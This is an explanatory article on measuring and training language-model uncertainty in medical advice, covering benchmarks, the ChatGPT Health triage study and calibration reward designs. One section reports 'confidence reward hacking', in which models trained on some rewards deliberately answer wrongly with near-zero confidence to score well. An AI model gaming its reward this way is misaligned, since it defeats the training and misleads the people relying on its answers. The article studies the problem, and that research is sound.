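A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. This works less well in conversation, where the probability of a single diagnosis is split between different wordings, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". A model that reasons in writing before answering may also give its final letter a probability near 100% just because it has already named that answer in its reasoning. OpenAI doesn't release these probabilities for its reasoning models.

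The second way is to ask the model how sure it is, which is called verbalized confidence and works with any chatbot. But the stated number is itself generated text, and it may not match the token probabilities. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, compared the two on questions from which they had removed the right answer. Llama 3, a small open model, stated an average confidence of 97%, while its token probabilities averaged 28%. For GPT-4o the two figures were close, at 86% and 88%, but both were far too high, since it chose the appropriate option only 38% of the time.

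The third way is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gives each answer. If seven of eight answers are "pneumonia", the confidence is 88%. This measures consistency, so a mistake that the model has learned and keeps repeating will also get high confidence.

### When all eight answers are wrong

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how often a model's repeated answers to a question agree but are wrong. The system it tested draws eight answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and searches the medical literature if they differ. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the first eight answers were unanimous for 746 questions and wrong for 100 of them (13.4%). On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong. A patient who asks a chatbot the same question again and gets the same reply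 has therefore learned little about whether it is true.

The researchers' remedy, ProbeGuard, makes two further checks on unanimous answers. One compares the reasons given for the eight answers, on the theory that a model with real knowledge will keep citing the same mechanism, while a model repeating an error will give a new justification each time. The other retrieves evidence against the answer and asks the model to reconsider. Wrong answers changed 14–27% of the time and right ones 3–6%. The difference is useful, but at least 73% of the wrong answers did not change.

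With both checks, the system answered about 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. Answering everything would have given an error rate of 13.4%, so refusing almost half the questions cut the error rate by about a third. The method's statistical guarantee only limited the error rate to 15%, which is higher than the rate from answering everything. Larger models should make fewer such mistakes than these 8-billion-parameter ones, but agreement still wouldn't establish that an answer is true.

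### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for an answer and a confidence score. In a second test, they replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted a model as abstaining if it chose that option.

| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence | Abstained when the right answer was missing | Wrong with confidence above 80% when it was missing |
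|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 37% | 42% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 75% | 91% | 16% | 83% |
| Mistral (7B) | 50% | 99% | 24% | 76% |

In the first test, GPT-5's confidence was about right on average, while the other four models were overconfident. In the second test, GPT-5 seldom abstained, but its average confidence fell to 69%. A clinic that ignored every answer with confidence below 80% would have caught about three-quarters of GPT-5's errors. It would also have discarded many good answers, since GPT-5's average confidence on the intact questions was only 81%.

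The second test is harsher than it looks because the questions still contained all their clinical details. "Insufficient information" wasn't really true, and a doctor would have wanted to write "none of these". The researchers also added warnings to the intact questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete, and counted it as a failure when confidence barely changed. But no details were missing and accuracy barely changed either, so a calibrated model's confidence should have stayed about the same.

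Other measurements from 2026 are mixed. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), the small model GPT-4.1-nano was underconfident, getting 93.5% of 108 cases right with an average confidence of 78%. Its confidence was usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but there were only seven wrong answers. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) had models spread 100% across four possible diagnoses. Two Gemini 3 models did best, and several models adapted for medicine put much of their confidence on clinically unacceptable diagnoses. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which isn't medical, tested 15 leading models on 200 questions. Newer models weren't always better than older ones, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, so a hospital can't assume that the model with the best exam score also has the most trustworthy confidence.

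### What makes a medical model abstain?

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, built a benchmark called MedAbstain from about 2,000 exam questions, half from MedQA and half from AMBOSS, a private question bank for doctors. Each question comes in four versions:

- the original
- the original with an added option to abstain
- the question with its most important clue removed
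- the question with the clue removed and the option added

The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to choose the clue and rewrite the question without it. They tested four OpenAI models, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1, and open models from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma families, most of them small.

The researchers measured uncertainty by conformal prediction, counting how many answers a model needed to list to include the right one 90% of the time. Adding the option to abstain lengthened these lists much more than removing the clue did, and doing both lengthened them most. The researchers conclude that an explicit option to abstain matters more than missing information. Part of this effect is mechanical, because a question with one more option can have a longer list. In one test, GPT-4.1-nano's average list grew from 5.71 answers to 6.71, exactly one more, which is not evidence that the model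 became less certain.

On the AMBOSS questions, the four OpenAI models never abstained. Removing the clue cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 60%, but it still answered every question despite having the option to abstain. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 45% of the questions without the clue, but also on 37% of the intact ones. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

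The instructions discouraged abstaining, which may explain some of this. They told the models that exactly one option was correct and to make their "best effort" to select it. For a small sample of questions, human annotators judged whether a clinician would abstain. Of 49 questions without the clue, they thought abstaining was right for 38. The Qwen models abstained on five of those 38 and on two of the other 11.

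Telling a model to be careful doesn't reliably help. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatric benchmark, found that the most accurate models still diagnosed too early and seldom asked for clarification. Prompts that urged caution made them abstain too often instead.

### ChatGPT Health and the dangers it named

Exam questions don't show what a chatbot tells a worried person to do. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. *Nature Medicine* published the results in February, along with a *Peer Review File* that contains many of the details.

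The team wrote two vignettes for each of 30 medical scenarios, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They tested ChatGPT Health on each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether friends or family had played the symptoms down. For each of the 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to an emergency department now. Three physicians had set the right level in advance, and for half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighboring levels.

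Among the vignettes with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health did worst on the most and least urgent cases. It recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergency vignettes (52%), always advising a visit within 24–48 hours. For patients who could safely have stayed at home, it recommended too much urgency in about 65% of responses. That rate was 95% when the vignette gave only symptoms and 34% when it included test results, which most people at home don't have.

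The chatbot's explanations show that it sometimes recognized warning signs but didn't recommend emergency care. In one asthma case, it described a raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood as "an early sign you're not ventilating as well". It then wrote that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure", noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and advised waiting. In another case, it correctly identified early diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood, but recommended care outside the hospital.

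The asthma findings probably didn't prove respiratory failure, but an emergency visit doesn't require proof. If missing respiratory failure is 49 times as bad as a needless visit, the patient should go once its probability reaches 2%. The chatbot's response included both the danger and the doubt in one paragraph, but recommended waiting because of the doubt. Its confidence scores wouldn't have helped anyone spot the error, because they averaged 79% for right recommendations and 76% for wrong ones, and the gap disappeared once the researchers compared responses to the same vignette.

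Reassurance from friends or family had an odds ratio of 11.7, but it mattered only in the borderline cases, where it raised the chance of a changed recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 40 changes in both groups combined, 21 were toward less urgent care. Only three of 480 borderline responses fell below the lowest level the physicians considered safe. Race and gender had no statistically significant effect, though the study was too small to rule out a harmful one for Black patients.

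The team also found that a banner with a suicide crisis line appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. Such a warning is worse than an uncertain one because its absence could reassure the people in most danger.

### Was the test fair?

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to another statement, reported by Medical Economics, ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and only a limited number of users had access at the time.

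One of the journal's reviewers objected more specifically that the 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes about two illnesses, and that 28 of the 33 errors were about asthma. The 16 test conditions hardly changed the answers, so they added little independent evidence. When the team tried four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. The 52% error rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general.

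*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations. It changed the wording of the question and the form of the answer.

| Question and answer format | Right level, all 60 vignettes | Too little urgency, four emergency vignettes |
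|---|---|---|
| Original wording, choose a letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, choose a letter | 84% | 21% |

Letting the models answer in prose raised the emergency error rate from 21% to 50%, although the answers were often sensible. For DKA without test results, the models typically advised the patient to check glucose and ketones (acids that build up in DKA) now, be seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Two of the six models also scored the answers, and they counted this advice as "24–48 hours". About 60% of the prose answers made going to hospital depend on a fact the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question. A physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe and doubted that the asthma case was an emergency.

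This is a serious challenge to the 52%, but it doesn't show that the chatbots triage reliably. The researchers didn't test ChatGPT Health, only one physician checked the answers, and the three original physicians had agreed closely about the levels. The critique also does little to account for the over-triage, since in free answers the newer models still recommended too much urgency somewhat more often than too little (170 judgments against 137).

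It is also unclear whether a real conversation would improve the advice, as OpenAI suggests. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), GPT-5.4's diagnostic accuracy was 13 percentage points higher when it questioned a simulated patient than when it received all the intake information at once, but DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy fell from 64% to 29%. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) found that models tend to commit to an answer before they have all the evidence, and some do so before receiving any clinical information. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026), the calibration of three small models worsened between the first and second turns. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study in which a model gave accurate advice on its own but much less accurate advice when human users supplied the information, partly because they left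 things out or misread its first reply.

OpenAI has since changed the model, and its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognizing urgency, asking for context and explaining uncertainty. Physicians rated the model's answers higher than answers other physicians had written with unlimited time, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. The announcement doesn't give separate rates for missed emergencies and needless appointments, so its results can't be compared with February's. In July, OpenAI opened the health product to US users.

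### Why "see a doctor" tells the patient so little

A chatbot can avoid most of these difficulties by ending every answer with advice to see a doctor. This sounds cautious, and Thomas Schenk, a physician quoted by Healthcare Brew, argues that chatbots should err on the side of caution because users may not know what information to give.

But advice that never varies conveys no uncertainty. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a headache and five of them have something dangerous. If the chatbot tells all 1,000 to see a doctor, each still has the same 0.5% chance of being in danger as before. The program that gave every woman a 0.6% chance of breast cancer failed in the same way, but the chatbot's advice also triggers follow-up. If everyone follows it, 995 people book an appointment they didn't need. If the doctors order a scan for one in ten, about 100 people are scanned, and some scans will show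 harmless oddities that lead to more tests. The five who are in danger, having received the same advice as everyone else, may accept an appointment in two weeks.

In the ChatGPT Health results, advice to see a doctor was too weak for some patients and too strong for others. The chatbot told all 33 under-triaged emergency patients to see a doctor within a day or two. It also told the over-triaged patients to see a doctor, when they only needed to rest at home. According to Healthcare Brew, it sent none of the non-emergency patients to an emergency room.

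Caution is still sometimes appropriate, but the chatbot should choose a follow-up that fits the particular risk. For example, a call to a nurse is worth recommending at a much lower probability of disease than an emergency visit is.

### What a useful answer contains

The better free answers in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study suggest that a useful answer states the dangerous possibilities, the missing fact that would change the advice, and how soon to act.

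A chatbot should keep its list of dangers short. Almost any headache could be a brain tumor, and mentioning this every time frightens people without telling them more than "see a doctor" would. The chatbot should mention a danger if its probability is near or above the action threshold for some follow-up. A 4% chance of a torn aorta easily qualifies, even when reflux is far more likely.

An AI advisor can use the same threshold to choose which fact to ask for. Suppose a person with type 1 diabetes is vomiting, the chance of DKA is 20%, and an emergency visit is worthwhile above 5%. A ketone test is worth a few minutes because it might move the chance to 1%, which is below the threshold, or to 70%, which is above it. Asking about a headache might move it to 18% or 22%, which wouldn't change the advice. If the person has no ketone test, the chance is still 20%, so the advisor should tell them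 to go. Without that instruction, a conditional answer can leave them waiting for a result they can't get.

The deadline depends on how quickly the danger grows. "Within 24–48 hours" may suit a suspected kidney infection but not DKA, which can become deadly in less time than that. An answer to the person with diabetes might read:

> Check your ketones now. If they are moderate or high, or if you can't check within half an hour, go to an emergency department. You may only have a stomach bug, but with type 1 diabetes, vomiting can also mean diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill you if you wait. If your ketones are low, call your diabetes clinic today and test again in two hours. If you are breathing fast, confused or unable to keep fluids down, go to an emergency department without waiting for any test.

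The answer omits a confidence score. Many models' stated confidence tracks their accuracy poorly, so "80% sure" could mislead. The patient can instead use the ketone result to settle the question. The model still needs rough probability estimates to write such an answer, but they don't have to be precise enough to distinguish 15% from 25%.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues counted conditional plans like this one but didn't test whether patients follow them. Some people will read only the first line, so the example opens with what to do and mentions the stomach bug later.

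## How can a model be trained to convey uncertainty this way?

GPT-4.1 never abstained on the AMBOSS exam questions, even when the main clue was missing. Ordinary training makes this behavior likely. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more common. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, "I don't know" always scores 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average.

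### Why models learn to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) proves that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's chance of being right. Developers also use such grades to choose between models. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

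Such grading can favor the less trustworthy model. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. One, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

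Some of the problem starts in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It would presumably make similar errors about a drug interaction described in a single case report. Later training could teach the model to express uncertainty about such facts, but grading answers only as right or wrong discourages this.

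### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy is to make a wrong answer worse than no answer. Let t be the confidence that a user requires before the model answers. The model scores +1 if it is right, 0 if it abstains and −t ÷ (1 − t) if it is wrong. If its chance of being right is q, then

expected score for answering = q − (1 − q) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (q − t) ÷ (1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence, q, is above the confidence the user requires, t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 for a required confidence of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the 3 as 2.) Answering only when q is above t is Chow's rule with the score for abstaining set to zero.

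Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust to the stakes. They tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so always replying "I don't know" would have scored higher. Models evidently still need training to respond to the stakes they are given.

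### Rewarding an honest probability

The penalty teaches a model when to answer, but a clinic may also want a number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to state a confidence c with each answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, gives 1 point for a right answer and then subtracts a Brier score:

- right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²
- wrong answer: −c²

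If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = p² − (c − p)².

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true chance and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model scores highest on average by stating its confidence honestly. A model with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.49 points if it states 70%, but only 0.40 if it states 40% or 100%. The first term, p², rewards the model for finding the answer most likely to be right.

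Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 20,000 training questions from HotpotQA. These questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. Training with the new reward produced almost the same accuracy as ordinary training (62% versus 63%), but reduced the average calibration error from 37 percentage points to 3. When they instead prompted the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, the error was still 34 points.

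The results were weaker on six other sets of questions. Ordinary training raised the average calibration error from 40 to 46 points, while the new reward cut it to 21. An error of that size is still too large for a clinic to use a 2% biopsy threshold.

### When one error is worse than another

Both rewards treat all wrong answers alike. For an AI advisor, each piece of advice needs its own penalty. Suppose a breast-screening system can output "no follow-up needed", "biopsy" or "ask a radiologist". The clinic requires 99% confidence for the first and 50% for the second. The penalties are then 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99 for clearing a woman with cancer and 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 for advising a needless biopsy. If p is the probability of cancer, the expected scores are

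no follow-up needed: (1 − p) − 99 × p = 1 − 100 × p

biopsy: p − (1 − p) = 2 × p − 1

ask a radiologist: 0.

| Probability of cancer | No follow-up needed | Biopsy | Ask a radiologist | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 0.94 | −1.00 | 0 | No follow-up needed |
| 2% | −1.00 | −0.96 | 0 | Ask a radiologist |
| 12% | −11.00 | −0.76 | 0 | Ask a radiologist |
| 60% | −59.00 | 0.20 | 0 | Biopsy |

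These penalties are close to those in the earlier example of Chow's rule, where clearing a woman with cancer did 97 times as much harm as clearing a healthy woman did good, both compared with deferring.

A 99% confidence requirement is too low for the running example, where 99.4% of the women are healthy. A model that ignored the scans and cleared all 10,000 women would score 9,940 − 60 × 99 = 4,000 points. The AI that clears only the 9,548 unflagged women and defers the rest would score 9,542 − 6 × 99 = 8,948. Training should therefore favor the better system, but it would also reward one that misses every cancer. Raising the requirement to 99.9% raises the penalty for each missed cancer to 999 points. Clearing everyone then loses 50,000 points, while the better system still gains 3,548. In screening, the required confidence has to exceed the share of people who are healthy, which can push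 the penalty into the hundreds.

### Why large penalties disrupt training

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why penalties like these are hard to use. An earlier team trained a model with a randomly chosen confidence requirement in each prompt, but the model ignored the requirement.

One cause was a common training algorithm called GRPO. It has the model answer the same question several times, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight answers are right. The wrong answer scores 1.75 points below the average if the penalty is 1, and 87.5 below if the penalty is 99. After the division, both figures become −2.65, so the algorithm treats a minor error and a grave one the same.

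Dropping the division restores the difference, but the wrong answer under the 99% requirement then has 50 times as much influence on the model's update as the one under the 50% requirement. A few such answers can outweigh everything else in a round of training, and because their number varies from round to round, the model changes erratically.

He and colleagues therefore multiply every score by (1 − t)ᵇ. This factor is positive and the same for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so answering still has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above t. They raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so the penalties start at full size and then shrink. By the end, when t is 99%, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one −0.99.

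Changing b gradually matters. The abstention rate swung sharply when the researchers kept b at 0, and the model again failed to distinguish between requirements when they kept it at 1. With b at 1, a right answer always scores one point more than a wrong one, whatever the requirement. The model can therefore learn about the requirement only from groups that include an abstention, which may explain the failure.

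They trained two open Qwen3 models on 30,000 math and HotpotQA questions and tested them on eight benchmarks. As the required accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That was still short of the required 90%, mostly because of obscure factual questions.

The researchers trained the model on requirements up to 90% and tested it on requirements up to 95%. It is unknown whether the method works at 99%, let alone 99.9%. They also applied the same requirement to every possible answer, but the screening example needs one requirement for clearing a woman and another for advising a biopsy.

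Leaving the decision to abstain outside the model may be simpler. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained three open models purely for accuracy. They then fitted a separate estimator that reads a model's internal state and predicts whether its answer is right, and withheld answers that scored below a cutoff. At the same share of questions answered, error rates were on average 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than with three methods that train abstention directly. The direct methods had seemed effective mainly because their training also made the models better at answering.

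Zhang and colleagues didn't test He and colleagues' method, and Zhang's team used factual questions with short answers. Still, an external cutoff has the practical advantage that a hospital can change it without retraining the model when a new scanner arrives or the clinic revises its action threshold.

### Which rewards can a model exploit?

A badly designed confidence reward can train a model to give wrong answers. If the reward is the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that it happens in practice.

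They trained three small models, from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families, on math problems and HotpotQA questions. Only the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model was trained on all the datasets. The table shows its accuracy.

| Reward | HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, easy | HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 21% | 53% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
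| Correctness + logarithmic score | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Correctness + doubled Brier score | 53% | 10% | 0% |
| Correctness + Brier score | 63% | 20% | 51% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 61% | 19% | 33% |

The logarithmic score, which adds ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, also gives the best expected score for honest confidence in any given answer. But its penalties have no upper limit. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points, while a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence earns about zero. Answering wrong on purpose therefore scores better whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%, compared with 50% under the doubled Brier score. As the theory predicts, accuracy fell proportionally most on hard questions, and some answers became "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. In medicine, these would be the difficult cases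 in which even an uncertain list of possible diagnoses could help a doctor.

The reward used by Damani and colleagues passed this test, but it is poorly suited to screening. The expected penalty for misstating confidence is (c − p)², where c is the stated confidence and p is the true probability. A model that says it is "99% sure there is no cancer" when the true probability is 97% loses only 0.0004 points, the same as for saying 52% when the truth is 50%. Yet the first error understates a 3% chance of cancer as 1%, which moves it from above a 2% biopsy threshold to below it.

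The Brier–log hybrid is more sensitive to this error. It gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so the same exaggeration lowers the expected score by 0.013 points, over 30 times as much. Tan and colleagues prove that a model can't gain by answering wrongly under this reward, although the table shows that training with it reduced accuracy on one set of math problems. Nobody seems to have tried it on a screening task, where the extra sensitivity might justify some loss of accuracy elsewhere.

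A model also has to be able to express small differences in probability. When He and colleagues trained a model with the reward from Damani and colleagues, it stated its confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points, although the prompt didn't require this. No cutoff on such numbers can separate a 1% risk from a 3% risk.

### Calibration training on medical images

In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained two models to state their confidence when answering multiple-choice questions about medical images. The models were MedGemma-4B, which Google adapted for medicine, and Qwen2-VL-7B.

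The researchers made four versions of each question by combining the real image or a black rectangle with the original or altered answer options. The model answered each version ten times, and a Brier-type loss moved its stated confidence toward the share of answers it got right. A second part of the loss trained the difference in confidence between versions to match the difference in accuracy. For example, if the model was right eight times out of ten with the image and three times with the black rectangle, its confidence should be 50 percentage points lower with the rectangle. A third part held the confidence near 50% unless there was good reason to move it, and a fourth kept the model's answers from changing much.

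The table shows MedGemma's results before and after training on the first set of questions. The last column is the area under the curve for separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Question set | Accuracy | Average calibration error, in points | Ability to tell right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (used in training) | 70.5% → 80.5% | 14.6 → 18.4 | 0.63 → 0.93 |
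| PMC-VQA | 45.5% → 46.3% | 44.5 → 9.7 | 0.53 → 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% → 23.4% | 65.6 → 18.4 | 0.49 → 0.51 |

On familiar questions, the training made the model's confidence a good guide to which answers to check. Neither this training nor any other method tested achieved that on MedXpertQA, the hardest set. The calibration error there fell because the model became less confident in general, not because it got better at identifying its mistakes. This is still better than being confidently wrong three-quarters of the time, but it doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to trust.

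The pull toward 50% would also cause trouble in screening, because a system that can't report 99% when it should would refer almost everyone to a radiologist. With the weights that Senoglu and colleagues used for one of their models, the first and third parts of the loss alone would turn a true 99% into about 84%. The comparison between versions may undo some of this shift.

### Cost-weighted training for image classifiers

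Developers usually train mammography software and other image classifiers with cross-entropy, a loss of −ln(s) for a scan with cancer and −ln(1 − s) for one without, where s is the software's score from 0 to 1. On average, the true probability minimizes this loss. To make misses count for more, a developer can multiply the loss for cancers by a weight w. The best score is then

s = w × p ÷ (w × p + 1 − p),

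which means that the weight multiplies the odds of cancer by w. Showing the classifier equal numbers of scans with and without cancer has the same effect as a weight of 166, the ratio of healthy women to women with cancer in the running example.

| True probability of cancer | Score with misses weighted 49 times | Score after training on equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 3% | 9% |
| 2% | 50% | 77% |
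| 12% | 87% | 96% |

With a weight of 49, a score of 50% corresponds to a 2% chance of cancer, so a simple cutoff at 50% sends the right women to biopsy. But the score is no longer a probability, so a radiologist who applies a 2% threshold to it will count the harm of a miss twice. A developer can recover the probability by dividing the score's odds by the weight. This is exact only if training reached the optimum, so the developer still needs to check the result on unselected patients.

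In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) keep the score and attach a statistical guarantee to how the clinic uses it. Their system picks out mammograms that no radiologist needs to read. They acknowledge that its scores aren't probabilities, since they trained it on balanced batches.

In most such systems, the developer trains the classifier first and chooses the cutoff for dismissal afterward. TRUST recalculates a provisional cutoff throughout training, using a separate tenth of the cases, and adds a penalty for any image with cancer whose score is close to that cutoff. This concentrates training on the cancers the system is most likely to dismiss. The system dismisses a woman's examination only if all her images score below the cutoff. The researchers then calculate an upper limit, with 99% confidence, on the share of dismissed women who have cancer. They count women rather than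 images because images of the same woman aren't independent evidence.

TRUST was tested on 5,997 archived examinations from Newfoundland and Labrador, 149 of them with cancer, and on 11,913 from the US and Australia, 486 of them with cancer. The table shows the share of examinations that each system could dismiss.

| Data and share of cancers kept for radiologists | Ordinary training | TRUST |
|---|---|---|
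| Newfoundland, 98% | Target not met | 19.7% |
| Newfoundland, 95% | Target not met | 21.7% |
| US and Australia, 98% | 7.0% | 14.3% |
| US and Australia, 95% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. At the 98% target, TRUST dismissed about 1,184 women in Newfoundland and could have missed at most two cancers. If it missed two, the upper bound on the cancer rate among dismissed women would be about 0.7%, which meets a 1% limit but not a 0.1% one. To certify a rate below 0.1%, a clinic would need at least 4,600 dismissed examinations with no cancers. The bound also depends on the dataset, in which 2.5% of women had cancer, so a program with a different prevalence would have to recalculate it.

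### When the model abstains on everything

Training can get stuck on a model that always defers, since such a model never makes a mistake of its own. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with a simple maze in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. A program earned 1 point for reaching the goal, 0.4 for retreating to a safe square and nothing for hitting a wall or running out of time. Within a few training steps, it always retreated. With one standard algorithm, this happened whenever the reward for retreating was 0.3 or more, while a reward of 0.1 made the program stop retreating altogether.

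The program gets stuck because it learns only from what it tries. Once it retreats 999 times in 1,000, it almost never reaches the goal, so training has hardly any successes to reinforce. Arora and colleagues replaced the expected score with

(1 − r) × ln(chance of success) + r × ln(chance of no error),

where r is the reward for retreating. With logarithms, raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as raising it from 10% to 100%, so a program that has almost stopped trying still has a strong incentive to start again.

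On problems from AIME, a difficult math competition, this cut a language model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered its success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. If the original model always answered, the new one answered about a quarter of the problems and got two-thirds of those right. That might be a sensible tradeoff for a math assistant, but a screening program would gain little from software that declined to assess three-quarters of its scans.

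### Training labels that mislead

A reward for honesty teaches a model to report its uncertainty accurately on its training data. The next hospital's patients may differ from those in that data, and no reward can correct for a scanner the model has never encountered. The calibration error of Damani and colleagues' model was seven times as large on new sets of questions. When Shafie and colleagues trained TRUST on the US and Australian scans and tested it in Newfoundland, it could dismiss 13.0% of examinations at the 98% target, compared with 19.7% after local training.

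The labels may also be missing for most patients. Suppose 1,000 women have a similar patch on their mammograms, and doctors biopsy the 200 who also have a lump. They find 40 cancers, or 20%. Among the other 800 women, 16 have a cancer that nobody has found yet, so the true rate for the whole group is 56 in 1,000, or 5.6%. A model trained only on the biopsied women would learn to predict 20%. A model trained on all 1,000, with the women without biopsies counted as healthy, would learn to predict 4%. Both models would look perfectly calibrated on their own data.

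Following up the women who had no biopsy fixes much of this. In the Newfoundland data, a normal examination counts as cancer-free only if no interval cancer appeared for at least two years. Follow-up takes time and may still miss slow-growing cancers. A model trained on these labels will also learn to detect overdiagnosed cancers.

The problem can get worse after a hospital starts using the system. Women the AI clears are less likely to have a biopsy, so its misses may never enter the next version's training data. A hospital could prevent this by sending a random sample of cleared scans to radiologists and tracking later diagnoses for everyone.

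### Raters who prefer confident answers

Open-ended health questions often have no biopsy result to score answers against. Developers instead ask people to compare answers, train a second model to predict their preferences, and use its predictions as the reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model reproduces this preference. Training can then reward the chatbot more for sounding confident than for being correct.

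Using a language model as the grader doesn't solve this. Kalai and colleagues warn that such graders sometimes mark a wrong but confident answer as correct. They found only one benchmark that gives partial credit for uncertainty, and under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a made-up fact.

A developer could reduce the bias by having raters judge the recommended follow-up instead of the prose. For the person with type 1 diabetes who is vomiting, a rater could check whether the answer includes advice to test for ketones, when to go to an emergency department, and what to do if no test is available. Raters would then give a low score to a calm, fluent answer that didn't mention the emergency.

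### Exam questions and clinical decisions

Researchers have tested the main language-model rewards on math problems and factual questions, where a program can check each answer instantly. Senoglu and colleagues come closer to medicine with multiple-choice questions about images, but those questions have a fixed list of answers and involve no patient. TRUST is the only one of these methods that its developers have tested on an actual clinical choice, whether a radiologist needs to read a mammogram, and they used archived scans. No doctor or patient acted on the trained model's output in any of these studies.

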